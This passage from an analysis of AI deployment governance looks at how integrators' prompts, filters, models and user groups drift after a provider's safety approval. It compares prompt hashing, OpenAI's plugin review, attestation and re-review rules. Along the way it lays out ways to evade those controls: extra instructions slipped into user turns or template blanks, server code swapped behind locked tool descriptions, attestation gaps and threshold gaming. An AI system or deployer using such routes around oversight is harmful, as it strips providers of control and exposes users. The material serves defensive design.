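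In May 2023 an outside advocate, Sharon Maxwell, reported on social media that Tessa was giving dieting advice, which can worsen an eating disorder. NPR reported that the controversy led NEDA to announce on 30 May that it was disabling the chatbot indefinitely. According to Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*, NEDA said it had learned of the problem only the night before. Both sides date the upgrade to 2022, so Tessa's exposure time was at least five months.

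Tessa is the clearest case of drift here. Its clinical trial served a similar purpose to a provider's onboarding review by giving NEDA evidence that Tessa was safe to offer. The trial was still sound after the upgrade, but it had tested an earlier version that couldn't compose its own advice.

Abraham and Bucknall studied whether anyone outside a model provider can tell when such a replacement has happened. They define a "silent update" as a change that materially affects users' experience but isn't publicly disclosed by the provider. The change may be to the model itself, such as further training or quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. It may also be to the system around the model, including filters, search tools and the rules for choosing which model answers a question. The same model may also behave differently in a provider's chatbot and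 its API.

They scored OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21 on 29 questions. The questions covered version names, release notes, the link between chatbot and API, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. The evidence came from public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access, including archived pages up to a year old. The mean score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

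Providers did well at publishing information about their models but badly at linking it to the version customers receive. The table below shows some of Abraham and Bucknall's results.

| Practice | Providers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Uses model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as figures | 7 |
| Documents a name that always refers to one snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
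| Names the exact snapshot tested in a safety evaluation | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider match the model served to its safety evaluation | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to a particular model version | 0 |

OpenAI's forty-page report on its GPT-5 safety tests, for example, gives results for models it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Developers can request a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest to linking its results to the model it sells, because it names the snapshot it tested. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, so they don't all describe the model on sale. Customers of all nine providers must also trust the version name returned with an answer, because no public mechanism lets them confirm that the model, system prompt and filters are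 the ones the provider evaluated.

DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, is the clearest example of an alias's effect. The name deepseek-chat stayed the same while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. An integrator could have passed a review with deepseek-chat, changed nothing, and been running a different model a few months later. DeepSeek recorded these releases publicly, so an integrator that read the notes could have known about them. Eight of the nine providers publish release notes of some kind, but these cover new models and prices more reliably than changes in the behaviour of existing models.

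Buying a model through another company adds another party that can change it. Abraham and Bucknall also looked at seven hosts, which run other companies' models for customers. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran each model. Groq automatically sends requests for some older models to newer ones. Repeated testing can reveal unannounced changes, but six of the nine providers have terms that restrict such tests or could be read as restricting them. Cohere had the highest percentage score, 62.9% after an adjustment for questions that didn't apply to it, but its terms explicitly forbid benchmarking.

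*Silent Updates* is a preprint, and one person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the providers independently. Access to Meta's API was restricted for part of the study, so some of its practices could not be inspected directly. The scores measure only what outsiders can verify, so a provider with a low score may still keep excellent internal records and may tell large customers about changes privately. The study also doesn't count silent updates. It supports the narrower conclusion that an integrator relying on public information could miss one. The paper also proposes rules for which changes a provider should have to disclose or retest.

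### Innocent, careless and deliberate drift

The remedy for drift depends on what the person who made the change knew. Drift is innocent if that person had no reason to think an approval depended on what they changed, or if nobody at the company decided to change anything. For example, an integrator's model alias may start pointing to a new model, or its search tool may return a page that somebody has rewritten.

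Providers can prevent much of this by keeping integrators better informed. A provider can give an integrator a list of the parts of the integrator's product that the approval depends on, in words that the people who edit the prompt and sign contracts will understand. The onboarding review is a natural time to write this list, because the reviewer is already deciding what matters. The provider can also warn the integrator before changing a model.

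Careless drift happens when somebody could have known that a change mattered but didn't check. In the running example, the study-help company had demonstrated its content filter to the provider, so a manager who switched it off in month 2 could have found out that the approval relied on it. Since the company already had this information, providing more may not help much. A compulsory check would help more, such as requiring a second person to compare a change with the approved configuration before the change takes effect. The commit messages in *Prompting in the Wild* suggest that many developers lack a reliable written record of their prompt changes, and such a check would create one.

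Tessa also belongs here, by NEDA's account. Cass intended the upgrade, but there is no evidence that it intended to undermine the clinical trial. If the arrangement ruled out generated answers, Cass had a clear reason to ask NEDA before upgrading. If it didn't, Cass's part in the drift may have been closer to innocent, and NEDA's mistake was to rely on a restriction it had not secured.

Deliberate drift happens when someone knowingly makes a change that breaks the terms of an approval. The May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt was deliberate drift if xAI's account is accurate, because the person who made it bypassed a review meant to stop such edits. A company that returned to a provider under a false name after a suspension would also be acting deliberately, though nobody has shown that FoloToy did so. Reminders and forms don't stop such people, who can ignore the reminders and lie on the forms.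 The provider needs controls they can't bypass, or evidence that doesn't come from them. The prompts xAI publishes would count as such evidence only if outsiders could confirm that they were the ones in use.

A provider often cannot tell which of these has happened. The study-help company's new prompt in week 3 looks the same in the provider's records whether its author had never heard of the review, had forgotten about it, or hoped nobody would notice. The students face the same risk in each case, so the provider has reason to correct the configuration before it investigates the motive. The motive matters more when the provider decides how to treat the company afterwards. If the provider suspends every integrator that drifts, honest companies will learn not to report their own mistakes, and the provider will lose its easiest source of information about changes it cannot see.

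## Tying an approval to a fixed version

Binding is a technical control that lets only the reviewed version of a deployment run under its approval. If a study-help company rewrites its prompt, for example, the new prompt cannot run until someone approves it, so the provider doesn't have to detect the change afterwards or find out why the company made it. Similarly, a Unix program can keep a checked file open instead of looking up its name again, since the name may by then refer to a different file. How much of a deployment a provider can bind depends on which parts pass through its servers.

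### Comparing hashes

To tie an approval to a system prompt, the provider needs a way to recognise the approved text. It can keep a full copy or a cryptographic hash, which is a short string calculated from the text. The same text always gives the same hash. With SHA-256, a widely used method, nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash. A SHA-256 hash is 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, however long the text is.

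SHA-256 divides the text into blocks and mixes each block into a running value over 64 rounds, so changing a single character affects the whole hash. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. With a full stop at the end, the hash begins ef537f25, and the rest is different too. A one-word edit to a system prompt has the same effect. An edited prompt has about a 1 in 2^256 chance, or roughly 1 in 10^77, of matching the approved hash by chance.

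For the study-help chatbot, binding the prompt would work like this:

1. At the review, the provider calculates the hash of the approved prompt and stores it with the approval.
2. The company sends its prompt with each request, along with an approval number.
3. The provider calculates the hash of the prompt it has just received and compares it with the stored one.
4. If they match, the provider passes that same copy of the prompt to the model. If they don't, it refuses the request, or lets it through and flags it.

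In step 3, the provider has to calculate the hash itself. If it relied on a hash supplied by the company, the company's program could keep sending the old hash with a new prompt. The provider also has to use the copy it checked. If it fetched the prompt from the company's server a second time, it would reopen the gap between checking the prompt and using it, which is the kind of gap that let attackers exploit xterm.

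Alternatively, the provider can store the approved prompt under a version number, such as version 3. The company then sends that number with each request and the provider inserts the text, so the company can't send the wrong prompt. But the number isn't calculated from the text, so it stays the same if someone edits the prompt. This works only if nobody can edit version 3 after the review. If the company can leave out the number and get the latest version, it is using an alias, and the prompt can change after approval.

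Refusing a mismatched request prevents any exposure, but a typing error could take the whole product offline. Flagging the request instead keeps the product running, but any exposure lasts until someone acts on the flag.

A hash shows that the text has changed, but not whether the change matters. Many of the edits that Tafreshipour and colleagues found only reworded a prompt, but each would have changed the hash, as removing a safety rule would.

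Instructions can also be placed outside the system prompt. The integrator's program writes the whole request, including the text it labels as the user's question, so the study-help company could leave its approved prompt unchanged and add "you may also discuss other topics" to every question. To prevent this, the provider would have to bind or inspect every part of the request that can carry standing instructions.

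### OpenAI's review of ChatGPT apps

OpenAI has used binding in its review of ChatGPT apps, which let people use another company's service during a conversation, for example to order groceries or look for an apartment. OpenAI began accepting apps for review on 17 December 2025, according to its *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). By August 2026, OpenAI was calling the apps plugins in its documentation.

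An app usually relies on a server run by its developer. The server communicates with ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools. It sends ChatGPT a list of its tools, with each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The model uses this list to decide when to call a tool. When the model calls one, the server runs it and returns the result.

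Reviewers looked closely at the list of tools. As of April 2026, the guidelines in OpenAI's *Apps SDK* required each description to match what the tool did, and required developers to label any tool that could change or delete data. Apps also had to be suitable for users aged 13 to 17 and could not target younger children. According to OpenAI's *Submit plugins*, developers supplied at least five test cases in which the app should work and three in which it should decline.

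When a developer submitted an app, OpenAI scanned the server and saved a snapshot of the tool list. In *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, a developer quoted the guidelines as saying that tool names, signatures (the definitions of a tool's inputs and outputs) and descriptions were "locked for safety" after publication. Developers had to submit a new version for review to change any of them, and this was still the rule in August 2026.

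The lock seems to have worked as intended for tool descriptions. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez reported changing one tool description after publication and not seeing the new text even after reconnecting and reinstalling the plugin. Someone replied that ChatGPT was still using the reviewed snapshot.

But the lock did not cover what the tools did. In *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a reply on OpenAI's behalf explained that OpenAI locked the tool list at submission, while "all actual tool calls still make their way to your live server". Suppose the study-help company publishes an app with a tool described as searching academic articles, then reprograms its server after approval to search the whole web. The tool's name, description and inputs stay the same, so ChatGPT calls it as before. The description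 is now false, which breaks OpenAI's guidelines, but the lock can't prevent the change.

The same thread describes a case in which an app's versions were identified correctly but the platform failed to enforce the approval. An app can display its own interface inside ChatGPT using files called resources, which OpenAI meant to release only with the approved version of the app. One developer had put a hash in each resource's name so that ChatGPT would load the right copy. ChatGPT then began discarding the old resources before OpenAI had approved the new version, and tried to load one that was no longer available. OpenAI's representative confirmed "a bug that led to premature release of MCP app resources" and said a fix was on its way.

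Developers also received conflicting advice about backend changes. In *Questions About MCP Server Changes and ChatGPT App Re-submission*, a developer asked whether making a backend faster, without changing the tools, required a new review. The reply was that even backend-only changes did. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that calls went straight to the live server, where changes would take effect with or without a review.

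As of late November 2026, OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* allow a developer to change the server's code or its live results without resubmitting, provided that the published tool definitions and other commitments still hold.

By then OpenAI had also replaced the lock on tool definitions. It now scans the server of every published plugin daily, OpenAI explains, and developers can request an extra scan after making a change. The rules depend on what has changed:

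| Change | When it takes effect |
|---|---|
| New tool | After it passes automated checks |
| Changed tool definition | After it passes automated checks. ChatGPT uses the old definition until then. |
| Deleted tool | As soon as a scan detects the deletion |
| New code behind an unchanged definition | Immediately, without resubmission |
| Compatible new content for an interface file at the same address | On deployment, without resubmission, though ChatGPT may show the old copy for up to an hour |
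| New listing details or packaged instructions ("skills") | After a new review and publication |
| Server moved to a different domain | After the developer submits a new plugin and publishes it |

This is still a form of binding, because users don't get a new tool definition until it has passed a check. But software now does the checking for routine tool changes, which no longer need a new submission. OpenAI keeps the approved definition of each tool, but no copy of the program that carries it out, and its documentation includes a warning to developers that "server changes take effect before a scan can discover or approve them".

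The rule on interface files leaves a gap like the one with Unix path names, because the plugin's approval refers to an address and the developer controls the file there. A reply in the earlier thread on widgets had treated interface templates as part of the reviewed version.

OpenAI made a similar distinction for an earlier generation of ChatGPT plugins. According to documentation quoted in *Process for updating plugins*, a developer who changed a plugin's manifest, a file describing the plugin, had to resubmit the plugin to the store. But ChatGPT fetched the plugin's API specification again for each request, so changes to the specification reached users immediately.

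Microsoft no longer requires some Microsoft 365 Copilot plugins to carry a fixed list of tools (Levert, 2026, *Dynamic Tool Discovery for MCP Plugins*). Developers previously had to repackage, revalidate and republish a plugin to add a tool or improve a description. Copilot can now fetch the current list from the developer's server while it is running. Levert calls the fixed lists "explicit and predictable" but welcomes the change because new tools reach users sooner. An approval based on the tool list may therefore cover only the tools available on the day of the review.

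### Prompts assembled for each request

Comparing the hash of a whole prompt works only if the prompt stays the same between requests. Many programs build a new prompt for each request. The study-help company might insert the date, the student's course and a passage from the lecture notes. Every request would then have a different hash, and the provider would refuse them all.

The provider can instead approve a template, such as "You help students taking {course}. Today is {date}. Answer only questions about their studies." The approval fixes the wording around the blanks, and the company sends only the values that fill them. But if {course} accepts any text, the company could fill it with "biology, or who want to chat about anything else", and the hash of the template would still match.

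It helps if the provider restricts the blanks to a valid date and a course from an agreed list. Lecture notes are harder to restrict because they need a blank that accepts long passages of ordinary text. The provider can tell the model to treat that text as reference material and ignore any instructions in it, but models don't always follow that instruction.

OpenAI requires most plugins to use one fixed server address, but some developers run a separate server for each customer. These developers can submit an address with a blank for the customer's name, plus one working example for reviewers to test, but only if OpenAI trusts them and has an established relationship with them. The approval then covers servers that no reviewer has seen, so OpenAI's trust in the developer partly replaces inspection.

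If the program chooses from a small set of complete prompts, such as one for each subject, the provider can store a hash of each prompt. This isn't possible when another model writes the prompt during the conversation, because the reviewer has no finished text to approve.

### Fixed versions of the model

Binding can also protect an approval from changes the provider makes. The approval can name a dated snapshot of the model, and the provider can reject any request made under that approval if it uses an alias. This works only if the provider offers a fixed snapshot, and Abraham and Bucknall found that several providers did not document one.

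Developers sometimes try to make a model's answers repeatable by reducing its randomness or fixing the seed, the number that starts its random choices. Abraham and Bucknall point out that these settings can reduce variation within a snapshot but don't guarantee that the provider will keep running that snapshot.

A dated name is also only a label that the provider attaches to a model. Replicate, which hosts models for others, bases its version names on a hash of the contents, so two different packages will almost never share a name, and anyone who has the files can recalculate the hash. But a customer who receives only the model's answers can't check the hash and must trust Replicate to run the version it names. Neither kind of name covers a filter that runs outside the model, so the provider could change the filter without changing the version name.

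### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation can also tie an approval to software on the integrator's own computers. A chip signs a statement of what software a computer has loaded, and someone elsewhere checks the statement.

Suppose the study-help company runs its content filter on such a machine. As the machine starts, it hashes each program before running it, and the chip records the hashes where later software can't erase them. The provider then sends the machine a new random number, and the chip signs the hashes and the number together with a key that never leaves the chip. The provider checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, then compares the hashes with those of the reviewed filter. Because the number is new each time, the company can't reuse old signed hashes.

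Attestation shows only that the filter is loaded on some machine. The company could leave that machine running and send the model's answers through another one that has no filter. To prevent this, the provider can encrypt the answers so that only the attested program can read them. The hashes also have to cover the filter's settings. If the program reads an on/off switch from a separate database, someone can turn the filter off without changing the program's hash.

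Attestation also has a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. If the hash is recorded when the program loads, an attacker who later exploits a flaw in the running program may change its behaviour without changing the hash. Some simpler devices measure their software only when asked, so an attacker can install different software after one check and restore the approved version before the next. Every signed statement is then accurate, but none shows the change. More frequent checks leave the attacker less time. A more complete remedy is for protected hardware to record when the software last changed and include that time in the signed statement, which then shows the change even if the approved version has been restored.

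The integrator may also be the attacker. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, assesses 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models in use. The threats it lists from companies that deploy models include subverting attestation and lying about which model is running. Commercial technology exists for 15 of the 20 methods, but Ansari concludes that they are ready only for use with a cooperative deployer and users of low to medium capability, and that none is adequate against a highly capable state. These ratings are one person's judgement, and a second rater who checked seven agreed on five.

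The study-help company is not trying to deceive anyone, so attestation might work well enough for it. Cost is a more likely obstacle, because the company switched off its filter to save money and would now have to move it to special hardware.

### The study-help chatbot's three changes

The provider would catch the week 3 change at the first request, because the rewritten prompt wouldn't match the approved hash. If the provider refused the request, no student would receive an answer based on the new prompt. But the provider can calculate the right hash only if the onboarding review collected the complete prompt. OpenAI's reviewers did not require the complete prompt in 2021.

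In month 2, the result depends on who runs the content filter. If the provider runs it, the approval can include the filter's settings, and the company can't switch the filter off without permission. Microsoft has a similar rule for its own guardrails on Azure. If the company runs the filter, the hashes still match after the company switches it off, so binding without attestation would miss the change.

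Binding would also miss the 13-year-olds who arrive in month 5, because a group of users has no fixed version to hash. The prompt and model would still match the approved versions, so every comparison would succeed, and the provider might even take that as evidence that nothing important has changed.

The nearest substitute is to tie the approval to a type of account. The provider could require each request to carry a signed token from a university's login system. The company would then have to request a change before it could admit schools. But students could still share their passwords, and the universities would have to take part.

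### When binding delays a safety fix

Locking the configuration also delays good changes. Suppose the study-help company discovers in week 6 that its chatbot gives dangerous advice about fasting. Somebody could write a rule against this in a few minutes, but the provider would reject the new prompt until a reviewer approved it, and students would keep getting the dangerous advice in the meantime.

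Such delays can be long. In *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, a developer reported waiting almost two months for approval of a small interface fix. This is one complaint about a fix unrelated to safety, but a safety fix in the same queue could have been delayed too.

An update can also be delayed because nobody knows it is available. In private ChatGPT workspaces, the customer's administrator approves changes to an app. According to a reply to Shay-NoodleSeed in *MCP App updates / notification*, ChatGPT keeps using the approved snapshot until an administrator refreshes and republishes the app. At the time, ChatGPT did not prompt users to update or alert administrators that an app needed review.

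Tying an approval to one model version creates a similar problem. If a provider finds that users can trick a snapshot into giving dangerous instructions, it may correct this in the next snapshot. Integrators whose approvals name the old snapshot won't receive the correction. The provider can put a new filter around the old snapshot, but then the running system is no longer the one the reviewers approved.

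Letting safer changes skip review can reduce these delays. OpenAI, for example, removes deleted tools without waiting for automated checks. Deleting a tool usually just reduces what an app can do. Letting deletions from a prompt skip review would be unsafe, because somebody could delete the sentence that limits the chatbot to study questions.

The provider can also approve a fallback in advance, such as an earlier version of the prompt or a mode that refuses all health questions, so that the company can switch to it immediately. OpenAI similarly advises developers whose server changes break a published plugin to go back to the previous version instead of waiting for a review. Going back only helps if the previous version doesn't have the same fault.

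For other emergencies, the provider could let the company apply a fix first and have it reviewed afterwards. If nobody approved the fix within, say, three days, the system would return to the old prompt or switch to the fallback. This would deliberately allow an unreviewed version to run for up to three days, and a careless company might call every change urgent, so the provider would need to see what had changed and limit how often a company could use the exception. But running an unreviewed fix for three days may well be less risky than keeping an approved version that is already giving students dangerous advice.

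## Re-reviewing when something changes

Binding stops every unapproved change, including the many that make no difference to safety. A provider can instead let the integrator edit its product and repeat the review only after a material change, which is one large enough that the earlier approval no longer supports the safety claim resting on it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The integrator tells the provider what it has changed or wants to change.
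2. The integrator, the provider or an outside assessor decides whether the change is material.
3. If it isn't, the provider files the report and the approval stands.
4. If it is, the provider reopens the approval and reviews the parts of the product that the change affects.

Some makers of safety-critical software already work in a similar way. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) describes a company whose industrial control system has more than a million lines of code. Its engineers must analyse every change to the source code before they make it. They record on a standard form whether the problem they are fixing is critical to safety and how the change affects the system's general functions. These analyses are a crucial part of the safety case the company presents to an external assessor.

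### Why the size of an edit is a poor guide

Size is a poor way to define a material change to text. If a provider counted only edits to more than a tenth of the system prompt, it could miss the deletion of "not" from "Do not suggest diets", which removes three letters and reverses the rule. It could also count turning the whole prompt into a bulleted list, which may touch every line but leave all the rules intact.

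The purpose of an edit is a better guide, but it isn't reliable either. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that prompts, retrieved data and tools strongly shape a model's behaviour. An edit meant to make a chatbot friendlier could also make it more willing to answer dangerous questions. Tafreshipour and colleagues tested one edit that had an unintended effect. Somebody usually has to run the product before and after an edit to find out what it does.

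### Three triggers for disclosure and retesting

Abraham and Bucknall scored providers on how well they disclose changes. They also propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers. They wrote the triggers for model providers, but a provider could apply them to its integrators too.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark results shift by more than a set amount, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety questions, or the system gains a dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again in full |
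| Behavioural drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move away from earlier answers by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
| Changed component | The company changes a part such as the system prompt, a filter, the retrieval system, the tools or the rules for choosing which model answers | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

For the capability trigger, a company needs test scores from the approved version and must run the same tests on each new one. For the drift trigger, it needs a record of how the approved version answered. Software can then compare old and new answers by how often they follow a required format, or by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the company would first have to measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. For the component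 trigger, it needs only a log of component changes.

If the study-help company switches off its content filter, the component trigger only requires it to disclose the change. Whether it must also re-evaluate the chatbot depends on what it tests for safety. Tests on the finished chatbot could reveal harmful answers that the filter used to block, but tests on the model alone would give the same results as before. If 13-year-olds start using the chatbot, none of the triggers would apply, because new users don't change the components or the model's answers to a fixed set of questions.

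Abraham and Bucknall leave the thresholds open, since setting them means deciding which behaviours matter. Changes in rare harms are also hard to detect. Suppose the chatbot gives harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 risky questions under its approved prompt and 2 in 1,000 under a looser one. If the company tested each prompt on 1,000 risky questions, the looser prompt would do at least as well by luck in about four comparisons out of ten. With 20,000 questions for each prompt, a standard statistical test would detect the doubling about four times in five.

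Companies can also game a threshold by tuning a system to do well on the test questions while its other answers get worse. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the questions or giving qualified outsiders access to unpublished ones, but they expect this to only reduce the problem. They also expect providers to resist parts of the scheme, because precise thresholds make compliance more expensive and expose companies to more auditing.

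### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to assess high-risk AI systems before putting them on the market, and again after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. The company that puts the system on the market is normally the first to judge whether a change qualifies. If another company substantially modifies a high-risk system, that company takes on the original supplier's legal duties.

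These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Changes anticipated in the first assessment don't require a new one, and neither do changes to a system that isn't high-risk. A chatbot that only helps with coursework may well fall outside the high-risk category, although one that marked students' exams would probably be in it. Abraham and Bucknall explain that the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, give an indicative threshold for substantial modification based on computing power. The threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning, or further training of a model, so it is little help with the most common changes to a deployment,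 such as rewriting a system prompt, which involve no training.

### Medical-device changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices before the manufacturer makes them. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. For devices that use AI, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends a plan that describes the changes, their likely impact, and the methods for developing and testing them.

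In an earlier edition of the guidance, FDA recommended that manufacturers set the acceptance criteria for their tests in advance. A plan could cover both changes that people make and automatic ones, as in a device that continues to learn while in use.

The FDA decides what range of changes is acceptable, and the manufacturer then judges whether a particular change falls within it. Changes that follow the plan don't need a new review. Neither do changes too minor to have needed one without the plan, though the manufacturer still has to document them.

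A plan can't cover every change. FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change* (2024) discusses draft FDA guidance for all kinds of devices. If the agency clears a device because it is substantially equivalent to an existing one, its plan could include changes that significantly modify an existing risk, but generally not changes that introduce a new risk. The law also requires that a device be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get approval for an unsafe device by promising to improve it later.

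A provider could approve a similar range of changes for the study-help chatbot. The plan might let the company add courses, reword explanations and forbid more topics, as long as the sentence limiting the chatbot to study questions stays the same and each new prompt passes an agreed test. In week 6, the company could then add a rule against advice on fasting as soon as the new prompt passed, without waiting for a reviewer. The plan would not cover turning off the filter or admitting children.

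A series of small changes can still add up to a large one. Suppose a company allows each new prompt to produce at most 15% more harmful answers than the one before. Ten edits that each add 10% would all pass, but together they would raise the rate to about 2.6 times the original. If the company instead compared each prompt with the approved one, the second edit would fail, because the rate would already be 21% higher. Similarly, when a manufacturer seeks FDA clearance for a new device by comparing it with one that has a change plan, it must use the version of the older device that existed before any changes under the plan.

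### FedRAMP's rules for government cloud services

FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, used to require companies to request permission for significant changes. *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that companies could notify their government customers instead. FedRAMP said the old requirement had been one of the largest incentives for companies to create separate government versions of their services.

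A significant change is one likely to have a substantive effect on a system's security or privacy, according to a federal definition that FedRAMP adopted in a 2025 draft. The cloud company classifies each change itself. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out the types:

| Type of change | Example | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Normal fixes and improvements in a regular development cycle | No notice |
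| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing government data to new services | Notify customers within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that affects government data in a new way | Give notice at least 30 and again at least 10 business days before starting, then within 5 business days after finishing and after verification |
| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service to another class | Undergo a new assessment |

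Companies can already adopt these rules. Those with existing certifications must follow them from 1 January 2027, although some have a grace period.

Routine changes require no notification, and an integrator under similar rules could plausibly classify most prompt edits as routine. FedRAMP's tests would not help much in deciding whether an edit is routine, because they concern a service's security and operation rather than the content of its answers. Even a transformative change doesn't normally need FedRAMP's permission, though FedRAMP recommends that an outside assessor review the plan first if assessing its security requires human judgement. In an emergency, a company can make any significant change immediately, but must send the notices and complete any appropriate assessment afterwards.

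### Recording what each safety claim depends on

Reopening an approval doesn't have to mean repeating the whole review. If the safety case records which facts each claim depends on, the provider can recheck only the claims that a change affects. Part of such a record for the study-help chatbot might look like this:

| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Students see harmful answers to no more than 1 in 10,000 risky questions | The model snapshot, prompt version 1, the content filter and the definition of a harmful answer |
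| The definition of a harmful answer suits the users | All users are adults |
| The chatbot stays on study questions | The model snapshot and prompt version 1 |

Removing the filter puts only the first claim in doubt. Admitting children undermines the second claim directly and the first indirectly, because the 1 in 10,000 figure uses a definition of harm meant for adults.

Software could do much of this tracing. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, propose attaching to each piece of evidence a list of everything used to produce it, with version numbers. A program would then flag the evidence if any listed item had a newer version. Their example is a system that estimates the fuel level in heavy vehicles. If engineers merged two of its software tasks, the program would flag an earlier analysis for repetition because it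 used the old design. With more information, the program could also follow indirect dependencies. Jaradat and colleagues had not built or tested such a program.

Another method compares a description of the changed system with the original and follows the links into the safety case. According to *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021), it marks each part of the case for revision, rechecking or reuse. Both methods rely on people to record the links correctly. If nobody had written down that the definition of harm assumed adult users, neither method would flag the definition when the schools joined.

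It is also harder to narrow down what to recheck when an AI product changes than when a fuel gauge does. Nearly every claim about a chatbot's answers depends on its prompt and model, so a change to either could mean rechecking most of the safety case. Lee and colleagues propose a standard argument for such updates, in which the company shows that it followed a change-control procedure, that safety results are no worse than before, and that regular safety measurements remain within limits set in advance. The company also records who approved the new safety case.

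Lee and colleagues suggest showing that an update's results are no worse by finding no statistically significant deterioration from the earlier version. Used alone, this standard would let a company pass by running a small test, because a test with only a few questions will rarely find a significant difference. They use a stricter standard for comparing an AI system with the system or process it replaces. The developer must show, with a stated level of confidence, that the AI system is worse by no more than a set margin. This standard would also suit updates, because a company could not meet it with too small a test.

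Lee and colleagues also discuss an earlier proposal by Cârlan and colleagues for "dynamic safety cases", which link claims to current measurements of a system so that developers can partly automate revisions. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) supports the general approach for AI agents. It recommends that safety arguments track invalidating events and changes in assumptions, because people may be unable to keep up by hand when AI tools change the system and select or summarise the evidence about it.

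An integrator may lack information about the model to put in such a record. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested their approach on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. They conclude that customers like this would benefit from a safety case for the model that they could build into their own, but that developers of the most advanced models do not currently provide one. Without it, an integrator that learns of a model update may not know which of its claims to recheck.

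### The study-help chatbot under a sample rule

A provider could combine these ideas in a rule with three parts:

1. A change is material if it makes any fact recorded in the approval false. The integrator must wait for a review before making it.
2. If a change affects the prompt, tools, safeguards or model but leaves every recorded fact true, the integrator runs an agreed set of tests. The change is material if the results are worse than the approved version's by more than an agreed margin.
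3. The integrator logs all other changes and doesn't need to wait.

The rewritten prompt in week 3 is the hardest change to classify. If it drops the limit to study questions, it is material under the first part. If it keeps the limit and only tells the model to stop refusing ordinary coursework questions, whether it is material depends on the test results. A prompt that passes could go live the same day.

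Switching off the filter in month 2 is material under the first part, and no test is needed. The case would be less clear if the company had replaced the filter with a cheaper one. "A content filter is on" would still be true, even if the new filter stopped only half as many harmful answers. The approval should therefore record what the filter must achieve, such as stopping at least 9 in 10 harmful answers in an agreed test.

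The new school customers in month 5 also make a recorded fact false, because some users are now children. The provider would have to reconsider what counts as a harmful answer and then repeat the tests that used the old definition. Suppose it had let the company turn off the filter in month 2 because all the users were adults. If it had recorded that reason, the record would show that it has to reconsider this decision too.

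### Checking the integrator's reports

The main objection to this approach is that it relies on the integrator to notice and report changes. Even an honest company may fail to do so, especially if its developers keep records as poor as those Tafreshipour and colleagues found. A dishonest company can say nothing, or describe a material change as routine.

A contract can require reports, as OpenAI's terms for its cybersecurity programme did, and give the provider a right to inspect the product. But a contract only sets out what the provider may do once it learns of a change, so the provider also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the integrator's reports.

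The provider can get this evidence for prompts from its own logs by comparing the hash of each prompt it receives with the hashes of the versions the integrator has reported. An unknown hash reveals an unreported edit, and the check doesn't interrupt the product. If the program builds its prompts from a template, the provider would need to log the template separately from the values that fill it. The same comparison works for the list of tools, but not for a filter on the integrator's own computers.

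Records of how the integrator classified its changes can also help. FedRAMP requires cloud companies to keep auditable records of these decisions and provide them on request. Each formal notice must also include the reason for the change, an analysis of its impact and the name of the person who approved it. A provider that followed this model could check a sample of the changes an integrator had called immaterial. If the integrator had misclassified 5 out of 100 such changes, a provider that checked 10 at random would have about a 42% chance of finding at least one error. This check would miss any change the integrator left out of the records.

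Spot checks can cover some of the remaining gaps. A tester could open an ordinary student account and ask questions that the filter should block, or try to sign up with a school email address. A few such tests would probably reveal both the missing filter and the new sign-up rules, unless the company recognised the tester and hid the changes.

When a check reveals an unreported change, the provider can tighten the rules for that integrator instead of suspending it. FedRAMP can require a company under a corrective action plan to delay significant changes or submit them for approval in advance. A provider could similarly require integrators that repeatedly fail to report changes to get approval before making any, while letting those that promptly report their own mistakes keep making minor changes without waiting.

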